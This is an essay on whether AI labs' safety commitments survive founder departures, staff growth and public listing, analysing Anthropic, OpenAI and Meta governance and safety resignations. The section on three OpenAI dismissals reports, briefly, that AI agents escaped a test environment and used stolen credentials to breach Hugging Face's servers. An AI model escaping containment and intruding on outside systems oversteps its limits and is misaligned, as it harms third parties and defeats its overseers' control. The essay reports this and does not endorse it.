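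Harm to the company doesn't by itself distinguish the restraint that Anthropic kept from the one it dropped. The refusal hurt Anthropic immediately and severely, while the pause had not yet hurt it. But a long pause might have done far more harm in the end, because a company that falls behind can lose customers, investors and researchers all at once.

Clarity and visibility probably helped the military ban last. Hegseth asked for a yes or no by a deadline, and agreeing would have required Anthropic to sign a contract that said so. Google similarly had to delete its weapons exclusion publicly. By contrast, Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had reached a threshold, so no outsider could force it to decide whether to pause. But the company announced version 3.0 openly, so a lack of visibility can't be the whole explanation.

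Anthropic's response to the risk from rivals is more revealing. In both cases, it could have argued that if it held back, a less careful company might go ahead. Such a company could have supplied the Pentagon with a model for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Hegseth had told Amodei that others were willing, but Anthropic still refused. It seems to have treated the military ban as a limit on what it would take part in, whatever others did, and the pause as a way to make the world safer, which might fail if others carried on.

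The founders' idea of the company fits this difference. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and competitive pressure leads others to copy them. He says this works better if the company is in the lead. Losing the Pentagon as a customer left Anthropic in or near the lead, while pausing alone for a long time could have ended its influence. On this view, the founders were loyal to the same purpose in both decisions. But a purpose that requires staying ahead can justify dropping almost any restraint that would slow the company down, so it does little to protect the promises that matter most in a race.

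Theories of imprinting and the routinization of charisma explain less here, because neither restraint has yet had to survive a change of leader. Amodei negotiated the military ban himself, and he argued partly that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Even after such a public fight, a future chief executive with a more reliable model could drop the ban on autonomous warfare and quote Amodei's emails in support. The objection to mass surveillance would be harder to drop this way, because a more capable model would make such surveillance easier.

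## What are growth and resignations doing to the safety culture of AI firms?

A future chief executive who wanted to drop Anthropic's limits on military use would have to deal with employees who still cared about them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the company's researchers have already complicated its efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Whether Anthropic will have enough employees who care about the limits in ten years depends on whom it hires and who leaves.

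### Recruiting from the safety movement

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some former employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei.

Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and that came to see AI as a neglected danger. This fits Benjamin Schneider's theory that founders attract and hire people like themselves.

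The company also screened for values, at least informally. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a recruiter asking him in 2022 whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the co-founders had. The question probably put off some applicants mainly interested in money. But Vendrov recalls deciding to join during a conversation with a co-founder who told him that serious people in Washington trusted him, so the founders' personal appeal may have mattered as much as their cause.

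People from the same circles were still joining several years later. In November 2025, Carlsmith announced a move from a large funder of AI safety research to a job helping design Claude's character (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). But some prominent people in AI safety broke with Anthropic in the run-up to its stock market debut. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. If that view spreads, Anthropic will find it harder to recruit from the community that supplied its first employees.

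### More than 5,000 employees

Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by the time its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

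EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reported an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median Anthropic employee had been at the company for only about nine months. If few people had left, the company would have roughly doubled in size in that time. At a steady rate of growth, about 60 percent of its staff would have been there for less than a year.

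On February 24, 2026, about nine months before the debut, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. By Kedrosky's estimate, about half the staff joined around that date or later. They have spent little or no time at a company bound by the pledge, so they have less reason than longer-serving colleagues to feel that anyone broke a promise to them.

Amodei works hard to teach newcomers what the company believes. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post article, says he leads through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks to all staff, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". A founder can reach thousands of people this way, but they are learning the culture from one person. If he left, his successor would presumably address the same staff and could teach them something else.

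### Who stays and who moves

Two sets of figures allow a rough comparison between companies. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, calculated how many of the people each company hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the data company Zeki on how many researchers and advanced engineers each company hired for every one who left.

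| Company | Hires still there after two years | Hires for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic's lead in the last column mostly reflects fast hiring. Suppose two laboratories each have 1,000 researchers and lose 50 in a year. If one hires 1,100 people and the other hires 100, their ratios are 22 to 1 and 2 to 1, even though researchers were equally likely to leave either laboratory. A high ratio also means that newcomers are arriving very quickly, though it can look like a sign of loyalty. The retention figures leave out everyone Anthropic hired after early 2023, which is nearly all of its present staff.

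SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way round. If those who moved cared most about safety, the moves would have strengthened Anthropic's safety culture and weakened OpenAI's. But SignalFire attributed part of the movement to Anthropic being the "hot new startup", and people also change jobs for better pay or more interesting work.

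DeepMind's researchers have had other reasons to leave. Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent* says a quarter of those who left over the past year went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Former employees partly attribute the departures to DeepMind's changing identity, as Google concentrated on its commercial Gemini models and tightened the rules on publishing research. These researchers may have left because DeepMind broke a promise of open-ended science, rather than a promise about safety.

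### Resignations from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and the team's other leader, left the same week, but he mentioned no problems in his farewell and said he was confident that the company would build AI safely. A month later he announced a new company devoted to safe superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

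More resignations followed in February 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported on February 16 that researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit in the previous week and warned of risks. Eight days later, Anthropic announced the end of its pledge to pause. The researchers cannot have been reacting to that announcement, although some may have known it was coming.

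In July, OpenAI said that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave on the 24th. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) describes this as one of a series of departures as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Such an announcement shows that the company lost an experienced person, but it is not evidence that the person left in protest.

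Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 attracted far more attention. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) counted 169 million views of his posts within five days, about 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had received. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and accused them of "gambling with our lives". He was 27 and had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than on safety.

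The reaction inside Anthropic was probably more informative than Coxon's resignation, because his colleagues could see much of what he had seen and had more to lose than someone who had already left. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Several other colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns, and Amodei said he agreed with him much more than he disagreed.

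paddo concluded that if the chief executive agreed with the critic, they had never been arguing about the facts. A resignation is less useful as a signal when leaders already know about the problem and think the company should carry on anyway. Anthropic did delay training its next model in November, and Coxon's resignation may have contributed to that, but so may the political pressure and security incidents of the same autumn.

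David Robinson made his resignation from OpenAI public in early October, writing in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken". He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model releases, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about his departure. OpenAI therefore lost someone who could explain the reasoning behind its safety rules. After three and a half years there, he described himself as one of the longest-serving employees of a company founded in 2015.

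Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes parts of the essay that had appeared in TechCrunch. Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear, because it "guarantees periodic failures" and the failures grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection, but he had never met a colleague with experience running a reactor or making aircraft safe.

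Robinson also asked himself whether he should have stayed to fight for changes. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider big changes. He also wrote that much of the incentive for safety would have to come from outside the company. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was strengthening security and its work with outside evaluators, and that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down.

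### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI also dismissed three safety staff that autumn. They say they were defending safety, and OpenAI says they broke its rules, so counting them among the protest resignations would mean taking their side.

The dispute began in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. The third person, Jasmine Wang, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

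On October 1, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). It later said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give details or link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

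The three gave different accounts of what had happened to each of them:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said the reason she got was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department had not done so.
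- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning readable. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's norms at the time. OpenAI replied that their dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but said it mattered a great deal what kind of information the three had allegedly mishandled. OpenAI has not said what kind it was.

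Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, the lack of an explanation could discourage other employees from speaking up. Korbak had written on September 11 that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Colleagues who remember that post and don't know which rule he broke may decide it is safer to say nothing. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would make the rule clear without the company having to admit a mistake.

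### Employees who stayed and organized

Most employees who worry about safety have not resigned. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. According to Korbak and colleagues, about a third of the signatories (394) worked at OpenAI.

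Amodei, several of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed the petition, so it is not a clear case of staff opposing management. The signatories also committed to little themselves. They asked governments to create the option of slowing every company down but, citing competitive pressure, did not ask their own employers to slow down first.

Political donations show disagreement at OpenAI more clearly. The company's president, Greg Brockman, opposed Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who supported states' right to regulate AI safety. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that the OpenAI employees who donated most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. At Anthropic, employees and executives supported the same side. Donations cost money, so they are better evidence of conviction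 than signatures, but a few rich donors may not be typical of the staff.

Employees seem to have changed some of OpenAI's conduct. Brockman cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had openly criticized. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had also helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state legislators. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an independent auditing bill in California. The company said its positions depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. Curi's sources also pointed to a growing political backlash against AI, which might have led executives to make the same changes without pressure from staff.

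As at Google in 2018, the researchers have influence largely because they are scarce. Companies have offered the best of them hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. Few of DuPont's operators had that kind of bargaining power. But the researchers' leverage may not last. *Pacing the Frontier* says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and once models can do most of the work, a company will have less to fear from a walkout.

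### Why resignations are a poor measure of culture

SignalFire's figures imply that 33% of the people OpenAI hired between 2021 and early 2023 left within two years. Only a handful of former employees have published their reasons. The public hears mostly from people who are unhappy and willing to speak, so five essays in a year could appear whether nearly everyone at the company is worried or almost nobody is.

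Money also affects who leaves and when. In response to Robinson's essay, some online commenters demanded that anyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Disclosure would not show whether the person is right. But employees who can sell valuable shares can afford to resign, so departures from Anthropic might rise after its stock market debut even if its safety practices stay the same.

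No AI company appears to have published a repeated measure of what its staff value. A useful survey would be anonymous and yearly, ask staff whether they support a particular restraint, and report the answers by year of hire. If support stayed the same among people hired in 2023 but fell across the company, newcomers would be diluting the culture. If it also fell among the 2023 hires, some of them would have changed their minds or the most committed would have left.

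The survey would need to ask about a particular restraint because people can care deeply about safety and still want to drop one. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes this happening at Anthropic. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and quit about three months before writing the letter, partly out of doubt that the company's existence made the world better off. Zarkesh still believes that Anthropic selects for altruism and that Amodei cares immensely about the world.

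In Zarkesh's account, altruism is part of the problem, because employees who think their company will do more good than its competitors have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to work on making AI more capable. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress, and eventually it came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. If Zarkesh is right, employees could give up one restraint after another for years without any change in a survey that measured only whether they worried about AI.

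## What have AI firms set up to hold their commitments after the founders go?

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's employees gradually argued themselves out of their early caution. No legal document can stop people changing their minds, but a company's charter and shares determine whose agreement it needs before it acts. Anthropic set out its arrangements in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. They include terms for what happens as its founders leave.

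According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in the November sale and another $26 billion privately. The new shareholders bought a claim on future profits, and delaying or cancelling a model could reduce those profits.

### What Anthropic's directors owe the public

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company materially affects and with its stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose clause calls for "responsible development" of advanced AI, and for looking after the technology in a way that serves people over the long run.

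The duty would probably help most if someone tried to buy the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who said Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than the price, which gives them some defence against the buyers Shleifer and Summers described, who can outbid others because they intend to break a company's promises.

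But the duty allows directors to put safety first without requiring it. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce the duty, so a member of the public who thought Anthropic had released a dangerous model couldn't use it. Ortutay points out that a public benefit is likely much harder to measure than profit. "Responsible development", for example, could describe both the 2023 pledge to pause and the 2026 policy that replaced it. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told Ortutay that people in the Silicon Valley bubble really think their work is for the good of humanity and might not ask the right questions about it.

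### Who holds the votes

Anthropic has five classes of shares. Three of them give their holders a say in running the company but no claim on its profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holders vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | General matters, with 49.9 percent of the votes between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, called the Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the votes | No |
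| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Almost nothing | Yes |

Class F is a single share, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the founders previously had no extra voting power. They therefore gained it just as outside shareholders arrived.

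The share also separates control from wealth. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit. These figures imply that the seven founders together own about 10 percent of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. If they all do, they will own about 2 percent and still control most of the general votes.

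Class T is also a single share. The trust that holds it has five seats for trustees who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. NPR describes the trust as appointing four of the seven directors, but according to Ortutay, the trustees choose only three on their own, and the founders' votes effectively decide another three. The trustees nominate the seventh, but need the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and Ortutay reports that the founders are expected to control the committee.

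KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board through its trustees' power to choose a majority of directors. The exemption legally allows a founder to sit on the committee that limits this power.

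A vacant board seat can also give the chief executive more power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the rules before the listing, when the chief executive could break tied board votes. One of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May, which left six directors and made ties possible.

### What happens as the founders leave

As long as all seven founders belong to the Founder LLC, any four of them can direct its 50.1 percent of the votes. As members leave, the number needed falls to three when five remain and two when three remain. Two people could therefore control a majority of the general votes in one of the world's most valuable companies, though they would not choose the trust's directors.

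If the remaining founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes are cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split evenly over a proposal. If the Class A holders vote 60 to 40 in favour, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40 and the proposal passes. When the founders are split, the decision is therefore made by ordinary shareholders, who may care much more about the share price.

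The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Public shareholders then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. Directors serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. A hostile buyer would need more than one election to win all the seats open to shareholders, and the trust would still choose the majority. Class T has no expiry date. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, concluded that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

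This could take a long time. Suppose each founder has a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of leaving the LLC in any year, independently of the others. The chance that fewer than three remained would be about 10 percent after ten years and about 51 percent after twenty. But the founders might not leave independently. They left OpenAI more or less together, and a serious quarrel could split them or drive several out at once.

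Until then, outsiders will learn little about whether the trust can hold a chief executive to a promise. The trust already existed when the founders dropped the pledge to pause, but we can't tell whether the trustees lacked the power to stop them or agreed with the change.

### Choosing trustees and overruling them

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This resembles Max Weber's case of a leader's staff choosing the next leader, except that the founders are still there. It protects the trust from a chief executive who wants more agreeable trustees, and shareholders can't vote the trustees out. But nobody outside the trust can easily correct a bad choice. loops also pointed out that the trust's full agreement, which might contain other rules on selection, was not public. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article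 published in German by Bilanz, made the same complaint four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

The trust had four members when Anthropic filed. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health charity, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, had joined since June. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz called the trust a good governance body, "not an AI safety body".

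A former trustee's new job raises doubt about the trust's independence. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There may have been nothing wrong with the appointment, but trustees who hope for an executive job have something to lose by angering the executives, even if they own no shares. Requiring trustees to wait several years before joining the company would reduce the problem.

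The founders can also dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve, according to NPR. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a risky model, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralize their rights. Mowshowitz also read the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, a newsletter article by Popular AI (2026), says the employees' Class E shares carry votes on certain protections, which presumably include the trust.

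Requiring all seven founders to agree makes the trust hard to dissolve while they are alive and in contact, because any one of them can refuse. If the rule counts only the founders who remain, the trust becomes easier to dissolve as the group shrinks, but if it also counts those who have died or left, dissolving the trust becomes nearly impossible.

Employees would have a lot of money at stake in this vote. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, although that total may include the founders. A trust that delayed a model for several months could cost many of them millions of dollars. They could also believe, as Zarkesh's former colleagues apparently do, that a delay would help a less careful rival.

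### How OpenAI's board lost a fight it had won on paper

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI's commercial company fired Sam Altman, a founder and the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

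In Weber's terms, the directors clearly had legal authority, but Altman had much of the charismatic kind. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Their departure would have left the directors in charge of a company with almost no staff. Employees also had money at stake, because the dispute threatened a planned sale of their shares.

It is hard to know how much we can learn from this about safety commitments. Fortune describes the dismissal as "reportedly in part over safety concerns", but the board publicly cited concerns about Altman's honesty, and a later review found that a breakdown in trust led to it. The directors never asked employees to choose between Altman and a particular safety restraint. If they had named one and explained why it mattered, they might have won more support, though probably not from 770 people worried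 about their jobs and shares.

A board may find it much easier to remove a hired chief executive than a founder, because fewer employees would threaten to resign over someone who arrived two years ago. If so, boards like these will have more power in practice after the founders leave. That could help commitments outlive the founders, provided the directors still want to enforce them.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent and the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the Foundation's safety committee could require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk rules allowed the release.

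On paper, this gives OpenAI's overseers more direct power over safety than Anthropic's trustees have. Popular AI reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and, under the company's safety policy, request outside reviews, but to block a release they would have to rely on the directors they chose. Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with management would have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and might not be able to remove a majority.

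OpenAI's arrangement has a different weakness. When it began, the boards of the Foundation and the company had almost the same members, including Altman. The Foundation's right to dismiss the company's board is of little use if its members would be dismissing themselves. OpenAI also gave its founders nothing like the Class F share, so it needs no timetable for ending their control. Who succeeds Altman will depend on who is on the Foundation's board at the time.

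### Meta, where one founder has the votes

Meta has no separate trust or foundation, and Mark Zuckerberg, who co-founded it as Facebook, controls it through shares that carry ten votes each and give him a majority of the votes. Meta's Oversight Board rules on whether individual posts should stay online, but it doesn't choose directors or decide which AI models the company releases.

The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years, Meta had resisted shareholders who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings. The shareholders could put proposals to a vote, but the proposals could not pass if Zuckerberg opposed them.

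When Facebook went public in 2012, it told investors that if Zuckerberg died, his shares would go to the people or entities he had designated. An heir would inherit the votes without having to promise anything. A Meta founder with a strong safety commitment could choose an heir who shared it, but nobody could hold the heir to it. At Anthropic, nobody inherits the founders' majority, because the Class F share ends when too few of them remain.

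### Is founder control worth having?

Anthropic defends its structure by saying in its prospectus that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They built the company around safety, and seven people are less likely than one to act on a whim. They had also stayed together for five years when The Jerusalem Post reported on a draft of the filing. Their votes protect them from shareholders who might demand that a model come out sooner. Anthropic also told investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests, even over the long term, so shareholders who later object to a costly delay can't easily claim they weren't warned.

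Investors don't seem to lose much from this kind of control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can insist on extra votes when investors badly want the shares, so founders of better companies may be more likely to get them. The figures also don't measure whether founders kept their promises.

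At the listing, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". His refusal of the Pentagon's demands makes the promise to resist pressure credible. The promise to take as long as safety requires still depends on his word, and the voting structure protects his freedom to keep or abandon it. Google's founders had similar protection when the company dropped its commitment not to work on weapons.

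Mowshowitz was struck by how differently Anthropic presented itself to investors. In his reading, the prospectus plays down the danger of advanced AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and makes little commitment to slow down unilaterally. A month later Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, so he may have underestimated what the founders would do. But a future director looking for the company's official view of costly delays would find the prospectus more easily than a speech.

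Overseers can also be criticised for having too much power. Fortune compares OpenAI's old structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose sale to Unilever left an independent board in charge of its social mission. After Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, seven American states divested almost $1 billion of pension holdings in Unilever. The law professor Jesse Fried complained that the board members could do whatever they liked, however much it damaged Unilever, and "couldn’t easily be removed". Anyone who wanted a commitment to survive a change of ownership would want roughly that degree of independence. But the same structure would protect a bad commitment as well as a good one, so whether it is a defect depends on the commitment.

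### What the trustees would need to know

These structures create offices and assign votes. They can ensure that after the founders leave, somebody still has the authority to dismiss a chief executive who drops a restraint. They do much less to ensure that this person knows why the restraint exists or notices when staff stop following it.

Ernst Abbe dealt with this problem at Zeiss by recording his reasons and training his successors. Anthropic has published reasons for many of its safety rules, and the trustees could read them. But the company's purpose clause isn't meant to explain, for example, why the founders accepted a ban on mass surveillance and dropped an unconditional pause. Two of the four trustees had served less than six months when the company filed its prospectus, so they would have had to learn about most of these decisions from people who were there.

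The trustees also depend on the company for much of what they know about its present conduct. They receive advance notice of some actions, according to loops, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. A gradual lapse, such as staff no longer carrying out an evaluation carefully, would not trigger such a notice. DuPont's directors had full authority over La Porte, but the reports they relied on described it as world-class. Outside reviews would help, as would regular talks between trustees and engineers without a manager in the room.

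The trustees also don't decide whom Anthropic hires or promotes. Many of its employees were new when it went public, and the Class E shares give them a vote as well. In twenty years, most holders of these shares will probably have joined after the events that led to the company's restraints. If they no longer care about one of those restraints, the trustees could replace the chief executive but would still have to find somebody willing to run the tests.
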